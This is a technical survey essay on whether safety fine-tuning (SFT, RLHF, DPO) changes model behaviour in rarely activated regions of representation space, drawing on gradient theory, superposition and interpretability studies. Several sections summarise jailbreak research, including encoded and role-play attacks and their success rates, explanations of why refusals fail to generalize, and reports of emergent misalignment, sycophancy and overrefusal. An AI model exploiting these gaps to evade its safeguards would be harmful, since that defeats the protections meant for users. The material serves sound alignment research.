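# Whether safety fine-tuning reaches rarely activated regions of a model's representation space

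## What safety fine-tuning does and what it means to reach a region

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it picks up languages, facts, programming and a fair amount of harmful knowledge. Developers then train the resulting base model on far fewer examples to behave as an assistant. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this second stage that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful behaviour.

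Fine-tuning is much smaller than pretraining. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, an early assistant. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts with written answers, 33,000 for learning human preferences and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Over 96% of the data was in English. Fine-tuning the largest model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. A model can therefore enter many internal states that no fine-tuning example produced. Fine-tuning might also shape how the model behaves in those states, or it might leave that behavior roughly as pretraining made it.

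### The training objectives

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for a response and $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to that response. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which makes each token of a human-written answer more probable, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. Pretraining uses the same loss on ordinary text.

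Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people ranking alternative responses. A second network, the reward model $r$, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

that is, the reward minus a charge, set by $\beta$, for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is zero when they are identical. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain why the charge is there: the reward model is accurate only near the responses it learned from, and without the charge the language model may settle on a few high-scoring answers. Their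 own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs no separate reward model. Let $\rho(y)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ be the factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of a response. DPO minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\!\Big(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so that the preferred response $y_w$ gains probability relative to the rejected response $y_l$. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin add almost nothing to the update.

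The optimal policy under the RLHF objective, $\pi^*(y\mid x)$, is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, so it reweights responses that the reference model could already give. A low reward makes a harmful answer less probable but not impossible. The objective averages only over prompts in the training set $D$. For a prompt unlike anything in $D$, it specifies neither a reward for refusing nor a penalty for drifting from the reference model, and the model's behaviour is a side effect of weights that it also uses for other prompts. Ouyang and colleagues added a term that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text, because performance on some standard language benchmarks otherwise dropped. That term pulls the model back towards its old behaviour on ordinary text.

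### Activations, features and superposition

Most language models are transformers, which first turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Each adds its result to the vector, which then passes to the next layer. An activation is the vector a layer computes for one token of one input, and the layer's representation space is the space of all vectors it could produce.

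An MLP works much like a memory with keys and values, as Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, showed. Leaving out constant terms,

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i ,$$

where $x$ is now the activation. Each key $k_i$ reads the activation: the product $x\cdot k_i$ is large when $x$ points the same way as the key. The function $f$ often turns negative numbers into zero, and the value $v_i$ is the vector that the memory cell writes, scaled by the result. In the 16-layer model they examined, each layer had 4,096 cells, and a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of them. Human annotators found a recognisable pattern in the texts that most excited each of 160 sampled keys, from a particular last word to a topic such as television shows. A silent cell writes nothing, so training could rewrite its value vector completely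 without altering how the layer handles that input.

Single neurons are often poor units of description, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) instead treats a feature as a direction in representation space. An activation is then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Networks can use these almost perpendicular directions to store more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. This causes interference, in which one active feature makes others look slightly active.

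Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, they stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the general tendency: frequent or important features get cleaner directions, and rare ones can be packed together with less error. So a rare feature probably shares its part of the space with other features. Training on common features could disturb it slightly through this overlap, even if no training example activates it.

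To find features in a real model, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, did this for small models, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The reconstruction is

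$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i ,$$

with $d_i$ the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(x)\ge 0$ its strength. Training minimises the squared error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. In the largest dictionary, of 34 million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

This instrument works least well for the rarest features. About 65% of the entries in that dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Claude could list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them. They estimate that a dictionary would need roughly a billion working features to include one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. A missing entry does not show that the model lacks the concept, because the information may still be in the activation, spread over several related features.

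### Rarity and reach

A rarely activated region is a part of representation space that few or no safety-training examples visit. "Rarely" can mean several things:

- Activations may hardly vary along a direction.
- A feature may seldom fire. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) defines firing frequency as the share of inputs on which a feature's strength reaches a fixed threshold, and finds some features active on nearly all inputs and many on very few.
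- Training may seldom visit a position in the response, such as the point at which a model has already written a paragraph of a harmful answer. Researchers speak of shallow safety alignment when training mainly changes the first few tokens.
- An input or a situation may be missing from the training data, for instance an uncommon language, or a long task with software tools where the examples were all chat.

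Different definitions of "rarely activated" can pick out different regions. Suppose a feature is either off or on at strength $a$, and is on for a share $p$ of tokens. It contributes $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance along its direction. A feature that is on for one token in a thousand at strength 30 contributes about 0.9, while one that is on half the time at strength 1 contributes 0.25. A feature that is always on contributes nothing. Unfamiliar inputs can also produce familiar activations. If the early layers turn a request in a rare language into the same features as its English version, the later layers receive nothing new. Late positions in a harmful answer can be full of everyday words and common features. Rarity also depends on which text is counted. Instructions for making weapons are presumably rare on the web but common in safety-training data.

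"Reach" also has weaker and stronger senses. Fine-tuning can change the weights, the computation they perform on a given input, or the model's behaviour. A change in the weights alone is little evidence of reach, as the silent MLP cell illustrates. The computation can also change without changing the output, if the change is too small to affect which token ranks highest. Whether the computation appears to have changed depends on how it is measured. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports that the overall geometry of the activations barely changed, although the SAE features computed from them changed substantially. The behavioural sense is the one that matters for safety, so training reaches a region to the extent that it changes the model's behaviour there.

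Safety training may change a model's outputs while leaving the underlying representations mostly unchanged. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats accounts of this kind as hypotheses about particular models and interventions, not as settled explanations.

### Explanations of a safety failure

When a safety-trained model gives a harmful answer, we can't tell from the answer alone what went wrong. The same is true of a cashier who has been trained to ask for proof of age before selling alcohol. The cashier might sell a knife to a child because the training covered only alcohol and didn't change how the cashier handles knives. The cashier might also mistake a can of alcoholic lemonade for a soft drink, so the trained response is not triggered. Or the cashier might recognise a bottle of wine and start to ask for proof of age, but give way because the queue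 is long, so the response is triggered and then overridden. More lessons would help with the first failure, but in the second the cashier needs to get better at recognising alcohol, and in the third to give the age check priority over the queue.

Researchers can look for the internal signals that normally precede a model's refusal. If the signals are present and the model complies anyway, something overrode them. If they are absent, and adding them by hand makes the fine-tuned model refuse but not the base model, then training installed a response that the input didn't trigger. If the fine-tuned and base models compute much the same thing with or without the signals, training probably changed little in that region. Mixed cases are likely, since a signal can be present but weak.

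The usual terms for this problem come from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). *Jailbroken* studied jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse, and proposed two causes. The first is competing objectives, where the input makes safety conflict with other behavior that training rewards, such as following instructions and continuing a text plausibly. The second is mismatched generalization, where the input takes a form that pretraining covered but safety training did not, so the model can understand and answer the request but never learned to refuse it in that form.

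Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods, including a control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each of 32 harmful requests based on the developers' safety testing, at least one method worked on each model. On 317 further requests, the three strongest methods together succeeded on 96% with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. In a comparison that bears directly on mismatched generalization, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the 32 requests when they were written in a text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, mostly because it could not make sense of them. Because the more capable model was less safe here, Wei and colleagues doubt that scale alone will help and call for safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model's other abilities.

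Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, apparently after targeted training. But it also refused a harmless control request in the same role-play form, so the training seems to have tied refusal partly to the form of the input.

Competing objectives is a case of overriding. Mismatched generalization is vaguer, because it is equally consistent with a region where training changed nothing and with a trained response that the input failed to trigger. Wei and colleagues could not tell these apart because they had access only to the models' outputs. Later work still uses the distinction between competing objectives and mismatched generalization. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it according to the domains of language that training covered, and *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) uses it to study combinations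 of attacks that a model resists individually.

### Local training or general concepts

Mismatched generalization is associated with the expectation that safety training acts locally, teaching the model how to respond to the patterns in a limited set of examples and little else. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reviews studies in which further fine-tuning on harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. This fragility supports the local view less than it seems to, since a change that is easy to undo may still have applied widely before it was undone.

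The opposite expectation is that fine-tuning acts on general concepts and so affects many inputs outside its training data. If many kinds of harmful request share one direction, a few examples that link refusal to that direction could cover inputs that nobody trained on. Elhage and colleagues list such non-local generalization among the possible advantages of representing features as directions. *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises a related idea, the Persona Selection Model, in which pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. InstructGPT provided some early support for broad generalization, since it could follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, both of which were a tiny part of its fine-tuning data. However, Ouyang and colleagues had told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness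 during training, and the model usually complied with harmful instructions too. Its results therefore show that instruction-following generalized, but they provide little evidence about refusal.

Stronger evidence comes from training models to misbehave. In emergent misalignment, reviewed in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), narrow training on bad examples causes broad changes in behaviour. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) measured this spread by fine-tuning five models on unsafe medical or sports advice and then asking them about other topics, such as cooking. After a transformation that stretches rates near 0% and 100%, the rate of unsafe answers on a new topic rose roughly in a straight line with the rate on the training topic, and the models mostly shared the same line. Training only the last three layers gave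 a flatter line than training only the first three, for all ten pairs of topics. Sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, carried over almost fully whichever layers were trained.

The context in which a model is trained also affects how far a behaviour spreads. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 120 models on four behaviours under 15 different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Before any training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's activations from their default state. The farther a prompt moved them, the more the behaviour learned under it tended to stay tied to that prompt instead of spreading (the correlation was 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other). So the same kind of training can have local or widespread effects, depending on the behaviour, the layers and how much the training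 context has in common with other contexts. However, none of these experiments taught a model to refuse. Unsafe advice may spread easily because models had already learned it in pretraining, and refusal might not spread at the same rate.

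## Which activations a gradient update can change

How far the effects of training extend beyond the training examples depends partly on gradient descent, the procedure used for all the training objectives above. In a single layer, training does not change the output for an input activation that is perpendicular (orthogonal) to every input activation in the training data. This holds only roughly for language models, because they have many layers and are usually trained with a more complicated optimiser.

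### A single linear layer

Consider a layer that multiplies an activation $x$ by a weight matrix $W$ to give $z=Wx$. Gradient descent runs a training example through the network, computes the loss $L$ and works backwards to find the error signal $\delta=\partial L/\partial z$, which measures how the loss would respond to a small increase in each entry of $z$. The weight $W_{ij}$ affects the loss only by carrying $x_j$ into $z_i$, so its gradient is $\delta_i x_j$. For the whole matrix the gradient is the outer product $\delta x^\top$, a table of every entry of $\delta$ times every entry of $x$. With learning rate $\eta$, training on activations $x_1,\dots,x_N$ therefore produces the weight update

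$$\Delta W=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_i x_i^\top .$$

Now give the layer a new activation $u$. Its output changes by

$$\Delta W\,u=-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i\cdot u)\,\delta_i .$$

Each training activation contributes its error signal, scaled by its overlap with $u$. If $u$ is orthogonal to all of them, every contribution is zero. If $u$ lies partly inside their span (the set of vectors that can be built by scaling and adding them), only the part of $u$ inside the span affects the contributions.

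Suppose one training step on the two-dimensional activation $(1,0)$ changes the layer's output for that activation by $c$. An activation of the same length at 60 degrees to it has an overlap of 0.5 with it, so its output changes by $c/2$. At 90 degrees the output doesn't change, and at 120 degrees it changes by $-c/2$. A step that makes refusal more likely on the training activation therefore makes it less likely on the activation at 120 degrees.

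The weight matrices in a transformer's attention and MLP steps are all layers of this kind. *AGZO* (2026), which presents a method for fine-tuning without computing gradients directly, measured the gradient during fine-tuning of GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews. About ten activation directions per layer were enough to capture almost all of it.

Safety data are more varied than film reviews, and every token supplies an activation, so a few thousand examples could produce hundreds of thousands of activations in a layer with a few thousand dimensions. These probably span the whole space, so perhaps the update can change activations at least slightly along every direction. But the update is weak along directions where the training activations have only a small component, and we still need to know how weak it is.

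### How often a feature is active

The same sum shows roughly how much an update affects rare features. Suppose that features have orthogonal directions, and let $d$ be the unit vector for one of them. Only the training examples in which that feature is active contribute to $\Delta W\,d$. If their contributions all have the same size and direction, $\Delta W\,d$ is 10,000 times as large for a feature active in 1 example in 10 as for one active in 1 example in 100,000.

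In a dataset of 50,000 examples, roughly the scale of InstructGPT's, the common feature appears about 5,000 times. The rare one appears half a time on average, and it is absent altogether with probability

$$(1-10^{-5})^{50{,}000}\approx e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61 .$$

The assumption of equal pull probably exaggerates the gap. Once a model reliably refuses a common kind of request, further examples produce almost no error and contribute little, while a rare kind still produces a large error. Strength also matters because a feature active at strength $a$ changes the weights in proportion to $a$, and when it next fires at that strength, it multiplies the change by $a$ again. Its total effect is therefore proportional to its frequency times $a^2$, so, as with variance, a rare but strong feature can outweigh a common but weak one. Frequency here means frequency in the safety data, which developers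 choose, not in ordinary use.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) analyses an idealised model with fixed, orthogonal features, one for each hidden context, in which only the output layer learns. Training on one context therefore does not change the model's predictions for another. The first update changes the predictions for each context in proportion to how far fine-tuning altered the correct predictions for that context.

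### Evidence from vision models

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) worked out what the span argument implies for a two-layer network and tested the result on image classifiers. The experiments involved no safety training, but they tested the argument carefully on real data.

Their theoretical model is $f(x)=v^\top Bx$. The feature extractor $B$ comes from pretraining and turns a $d$-dimensional input into $k$ features, which the head $v$ combines into a prediction. The correct answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and the pretrained extractor $B_0$ is within a distance $\epsilon$ of $B_\star$. The training inputs, which form the rows of a matrix $X$, span a subspace $S$ with fewer than $d-k$ dimensions. With correct answers $Y$ and the loss $\|XB^\top v-Y\|^2$, the gradient for the extractor (their equation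 3.6, with a sign and a transpose corrected) is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v-Y)^\top X .$$

Each row of the gradient $\nabla_B\hat L$ is a linear combination of training inputs, so it lies in their span $S$. For any $u$ orthogonal to $S$, $\nabla_B\hat L\,u = 0$, so the features $Bu$ keep their pretrained values however long training lasts.

The head, however, applies to every input. Suppose the correct answer is $x_1+x_2$, the pretrained extractor already computes that sum, and the head starts at zero. The training inputs all have $x_2=0$. Training the head alone, which is called linear probing, brings it to 1, and the model is then right on every input. If gradient descent with very small steps trains both layers, the extractor's weight on $x_1$ rises from 1 to about 1.27 while the head stops at about 0.79. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly. But the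 extractor's weight on $x_2$ is still 1, and the head multiplies it by 0.79, so the output is wrong whenever $x_2$ is not zero, even though training did not change the extractor in that direction.

Theorem 3.3 in the paper gives a lower bound on the error outside the training distribution, which holds at every moment of fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\mathrm{ood}}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

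Here $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is positive when the test inputs cover every direction, and $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the correct map from input to answer. The cosine measures how closely the row space $R_0$ of the pretrained extractor lines up with the directions outside the training span. $\varphi$, defined by $\varphi^2=|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, measures the mismatch between the starting head $v_0$ and the correct head $v_\star$. The theorem guarantees errors in some directions outside the span. Kumar and colleagues suspect that errors occur in all of them but could not prove it.

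They then compared full fine-tuning with linear probing on ten distribution shifts, such as training on sketches and testing on photographs and paintings, or training on satellite images of North America and testing on Africa and Europe. Fine-tuning was about 2 points more accurate on new images from the training distribution (85.1% against 82.9%) and 7 points less accurate outside it (59.3% against 66.2%). Linear probing did better on eight of the ten shifts, and the two exceptions were datasets designed to replicate the original. Using out-of-distribution accuracy to choose when to stop training narrowed the gap only slightly, to 61.3% against 67.1%. Training the head first and then the whole network gave the highest accuracy both in distribution (85.7%) and out of distribution (68.9%). This fits the role of $\varphi$ in the theorem.

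These results carry over to safety training only in part. A language model already has a working output layer when safety training begins, so the mismatch behind the theorem should be much smaller. The pretrained image features were also already good for unfamiliar images, and fine-tuning did harm by disturbing how the network used them. But in safety training, developers usually want to change the base model's response to an unfamiliar harmful request, so the training fails if it leaves that response as it was.

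The network's features also moved much more than the linear theory might suggest. Kumar and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning shifted the features of a 50-layer network on one dataset of animal pictures. The average distance was 0.0188 for familiar kinds of animal and 0.0167 for unfamiliar ones. Features for the unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but still 89% as far. Those images were surely not orthogonal to the training images, and a deep network can also spread an update in other ways.

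### What spreads an update in a deep network

When training changes every layer, a layer's output for a given input changes, to first order, by $\Delta W\,u+W\,\Delta u$, where $u$ is the activation entering the layer and $\Delta u$ is the change in $u$ caused by updates to earlier layers. The span argument sets only the first term to zero. More generally, *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) gives the change in an activation as approximately $J\,\Delta\theta$, where $\Delta\theta$ is the update to all the model's parameters and $J$ is the matrix of the activation's derivatives with respect to those parameters. A harmful request in an unusual format still contains familiar words, so training on ordinary requests is likely to change its early activations. This helps if the changed features represent the request's harmful meaning, but may do little if they only reflect its vocabulary.

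In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in vision experiments that the choice of layers to train can matter a lot. On tissue images from different hospitals, training only the first, embedding layer gave 95.6% accuracy on unfamiliar data, compared with 92.3% for full fine-tuning. On satellite images, training only the last three layers gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for full fine-tuning. They also studied a two-layer model in which the new data contain a few directions missing from the old data. Training only the first layer can learn those directions and keep what the model knew. Full fine-tuning also changes the last layer and spoils predictions outside the span of the new data, so an update can spread widely through a later layer and still do damage.

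**Nonlinearity.** Between linear layers, a network applies functions such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and so makes activations overlap more. If two orthogonal vectors pass through a wide layer with random weights and a ReLU, the results have a cosine of about $1/\pi$, or 0.32, because neither can have negative entries. In the next layer, an update from one input would change the output for the other about a third as much. Trained weights aren't random, so the figure is only a guide. The overlap doesn't depend on what the inputs mean, so it spreads refusal to harmless inputs as readily as to harmful ones. ReLU can also block an update, as in the silent MLP cell described earlier.

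An update can affect every input if all activations share a component. For example, if half of each activation's squared length lies along one shared direction and the rest is different for every input, any two activations are at 60 degrees, and every input gets half the effect of every update. *ZO-Act* (2026) reports some evidence of such a component. In three layers of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, the dominant direction of the activations hardly changed during fine-tuning on a reading task, and that direction captured a clear share of the gradient. The dominant direction in a set of activations is often close to their average, so it may well be present on most inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

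Training only on refusals would change the model's response to such a component so that it refused everything. Real datasets also contain ordinary requests with helpful answers, which have the opposite effect along the shared direction. When the two effects balance, the shared component sets a default, and the model has to use other directions to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If most of the data are ordinary requests, the default is presumably to answer. The model would then answer an unfamiliar harmful request that lacks the distinguishing directions, even though training had changed the request's activations.

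**Overlapping features.** Superposition means that a rare feature usually isn't orthogonal to common ones. If the two features from the frequency argument, whose effects on the weights differ 10,000-fold, have directions with a cosine of 0.05, the common feature's examples change the layer's response to the rare feature 500 times as much as the rare feature's own examples do. Developers would want this if the overlap reflects a shared meaning, as it might for two kinds of weapon. If the features are unrelated and overlap only because the network has limited dimensions, the cosine is as likely to be negative as positive, and training could make refusal less likely when the rare feature is active.

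Developers commonly train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size. On the first step this leaves only the sign of each gradient entry, so the update uses $\mathrm{sign}(x)$ in place of $x$. For example, plain gradient descent on the training activation $(1,0.1)$ has no effect on the orthogonal activation $(-0.1,1)$. With Adam, the overlaps with $\mathrm{sign}(x)=(1,1)$ are $1+0.1=1.1$ for the training activation and $-0.1+1=0.9$ for the other, so the other changes 82% as much. An entry of exactly zero still produces no update, so in the earlier example with the activation $(1,0)$, Adam's update would stay within the span.

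Adam also narrows the gap between common and rare features. If each feature had its own weights and Adam ran at its usual settings with one example per step, an isolated gradient would be divided by a small running average, and the 10,000-fold difference in pull would shrink to about 1,000-fold. These figures are derived from the update rule, not measured on a language model. It is hard to say whether Adam helps overall, because boosting a rare feature's gradients is useful, but the spread into orthogonal directions depends on how the network happens to arrange its coordinates and not on what the inputs mean. The vision experiments of Lee and colleagues offer at best indirect evidence. In those experiments, the choice of layers mattered in a similar way but somewhat less under AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

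**Weight decay** shrinks all weights by a small fraction at each step, which affects every direction, visited or not. Gradients from the training data can offset this shrinkage only in visited directions. The effect is small in a short run. With a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a decay coefficient of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the weights shrink by about 0.1%. In unvisited directions, weight decay weakens whatever the model learned in pretraining without adding information about what to refuse, so it is unlikely to make the model safer.

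In a whole network, safety training probably affects some directions that its examples don't activate. The examples still control what happens in the directions they do activate, but the effect elsewhere depends on unplanned overlaps.

### How training on one example changes another

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, put these overlaps into a single formula. Let the model take one small gradient step on a prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$. For a single predicted token, the log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ change by

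$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\,\mathcal A(x_o)\,\mathcal K(x_o,x_u)\,\mathcal G(x_u,y_u).$$

$\mathcal G$, the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, drives the update. $\mathcal K$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how similarly the model treats the two prompts. It consists of the inner products between the gradients of the model's output scores on the two prompts. $\mathcal A$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add up to one.

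For a single linear layer, $\mathcal K$ is $x_o\cdot x_u$ times the identity matrix, which reproduces the span argument. In a deep network, each weight matrix adds a term equal to the overlap of the two activations at that layer multiplied by the overlap of the signals backpropagated to it. Two prompts can therefore have orthogonal activations in one layer and still influence each other through the other layers.

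*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the formula in full and illustrates it with handwritten digits. After a gradient step on an image of a 4, the network also gives more probability to "4" for an image of a 9, which looks similar, but its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. The ranking of these similarities stayed fairly stable through most of training, so the effects of single steps can add up. The derivation covers plain gradient descent, and Ren leaves momentum and Adam to future work.

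The language-model experiments tracked 500 prompts while models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters trained on 5,000 examples. Rephrasings of a training answer became more probable at first, then less so as probability shifted to the exact wording. Answers with their words in random order became less probable from the start. Answers to other questions in the training set kept becoming more probable, even though they made no sense as replies. Ren and Sutherland suggest this may cause some hallucinations. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected responses. When those are already improbable, this can shift probability from nearly all responses to the single most likely one, and if training continues too long, even the preferred response becomes less probable. Similarity to the model therefore differs from similarity of meaning, and some effects on other responses arise only because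 probabilities must sum to one.

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied the same formula to safety training, looking at the first token of the response. They trained three base models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then resisted over 90% of harmful requests but also refused more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). Refusal rates for the two kinds of request rose together. The kernel similarity between harmful requests and harmless ones that sounded harmful was high and stayed roughly constant, so standard training did little to separate them. The probability of refusal reached about 10% partway through training even for an ordinary question about how hurricanes form.

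This is good evidence that refusal spreads well beyond its training examples, at least to inputs that the model represents in a similar way. It is also evidence that the spread does not stop at harmful requests. Lu and colleagues prove a bound that ties the kernel to activations. If the layers after layer $\ell$ are frozen, and some smoothness conditions hold, then up to a small remainder

$$\|\mathcal K(x',x)\|_F\le c_\ell\,h_{x'}^\top Q_\ell\,h_x ,$$

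where $h_{x'}$ and $h_x$ are the two prompts' activations at that layer, $c_\ell$ is a constant and $Q_\ell$ weights the directions. Because this is an upper limit, a small weighted overlap means that one prompt has little influence on the other, while a large overlap doesn't guarantee much influence. They used it to design a preliminary stage of training that pushes the activations of harmful and harmful-sounding requests apart, after which refusal spilled over less. The same bound implies that a harmful request with little overlap would gain little from the refusals in the data, though only when the later layers stay fixed, which in ordinary safety training they do not.

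### What a theoretical guarantee assumes about coverage

If training reaches only what its examples cover, any proof that RLHF generalizes has to assume something about coverage. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, state their assumption openly. They describe each prompt $x$ and response $a$ by a fixed feature vector $\phi(x,a)$, take the reward to be a linear function of it, and assume that for every prompt and response

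$$\phi(x,a)=V_S\,b_S(x,a)+r_S(x,a),\qquad \|r_S(x,a)\|\le\epsilon_n=O(1/n).$$

The matrix $V_S$ records how the features vary across responses to the $n$ training prompts. The first term is the part of the feature vector inside the span of that variation, and $r_S$ is the part outside. Under this assumption, the gap between the trained model's average reward (minus the usual KL penalty) and the best possible value shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. This rate does not depend on the number of feature dimensions. Simulations with 24 and 32 dimensions agreed with the predicted rate.

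For rarely activated regions, making the assumption means presupposing most of what is in question. It applies to the worst case over all prompts and responses, so a single feature that the training examples don't cover can make it false. With 50,000 examples, a feature active in 1 example in 100,000 is more likely than not to be missing. In that case, the part outside the span has not shrunk at all. It would take about 300,000 examples to include the feature at least once with 95% probability.

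Even then the guarantee would be weak. Its constant depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue of $V_S$, which is roughly the variation in the least-covered direction that training visited. For a feature that rare, the eigenvalue could be around $10^{-5}$. The constant has two such eigenvalues in its denominator, so it could be around ten billion. The guarantee also applies only to reward averaged over prompts. A model that always failed on one prompt in 100,000 would have almost the same average reward, even though those failures might be the ones that matter most for safety.

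## Where safety training changes the weights

Researchers can also look for the effects of safety training directly, by comparing a model's weights before and after it. The difference, $\Delta W$, is often very small and can leave the parts of the model that produce harmful text almost unchanged. But many small changes can add up to a large shift in the activations, so researchers can't tell from this alone how far the training reaches.

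### An offset around intact toxic components

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a small early language model, less toxic. Each training pair consisted of an ordinary and a toxic continuation of the same Wikipedia sentence. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

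Before training the model, they had located some of the components responsible for its toxicity. They fitted a linear classifier, or probe, to the last layer's activations, and it distinguished toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then searched the MLP layers for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations lowered toxicity to 0.305, which is good evidence that such vectors help cause it.

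DPO barely changed these vectors. Every parameter in the network kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value. What changed was how strongly the activations triggered the toxic vectors. Lee and colleagues define the activation region of a key vector $k_i$ as

$$\gamma(k_i)=\{\,g\in\mathbb{R}^d : \sigma(k_i\cdot g)>0\,\},$$

where $\sigma$ is now the MLP's activation function. This is the set of activations $g$ for which the memory cell writes its value vector with positive strength. After DPO, the activations for a given prompt had moved by an offset $\delta_x=x_{\mathrm{DPO}}-x_{\mathrm{GPT2}}$. The offset was similar from prompt to prompt and pointed away from the toxic regions.

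Much of the offset came from the value vectors of earlier layers, even though most of these vectors had shifted in the opposite direction. This happened because GPT-2's activation function, GeLU, turns many negative inputs into small negative numbers instead of zero, so an inactive cell still writes a little of its value vector with the sign reversed. The 19 layers before the one they examined contain about 78,000 cells, most of them inactive on any given prompt, and their tiny contributions add up.

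This suggests that the offset could reach well beyond the training data, since most cells are also inactive on other inputs. Lee and colleagues measured it only on prompts that provoke toxicity, so this is a guess. The model did become slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text, perhaps because the offset also affects ordinary inputs, but there are other possible causes.

To test their account, they scaled up seven of the toxic key vectors in the trained model, and toxicity returned to 0.458. Under the definition above, which leaves out bias terms, multiplying a key by a positive number cannot change the sign of $k_i\cdot g$, so this increased the activation inside the toxic regions but did not enlarge them, contrary to their description. The result suggests that many activations were still inside the toxic regions after DPO, but less deeply than before.

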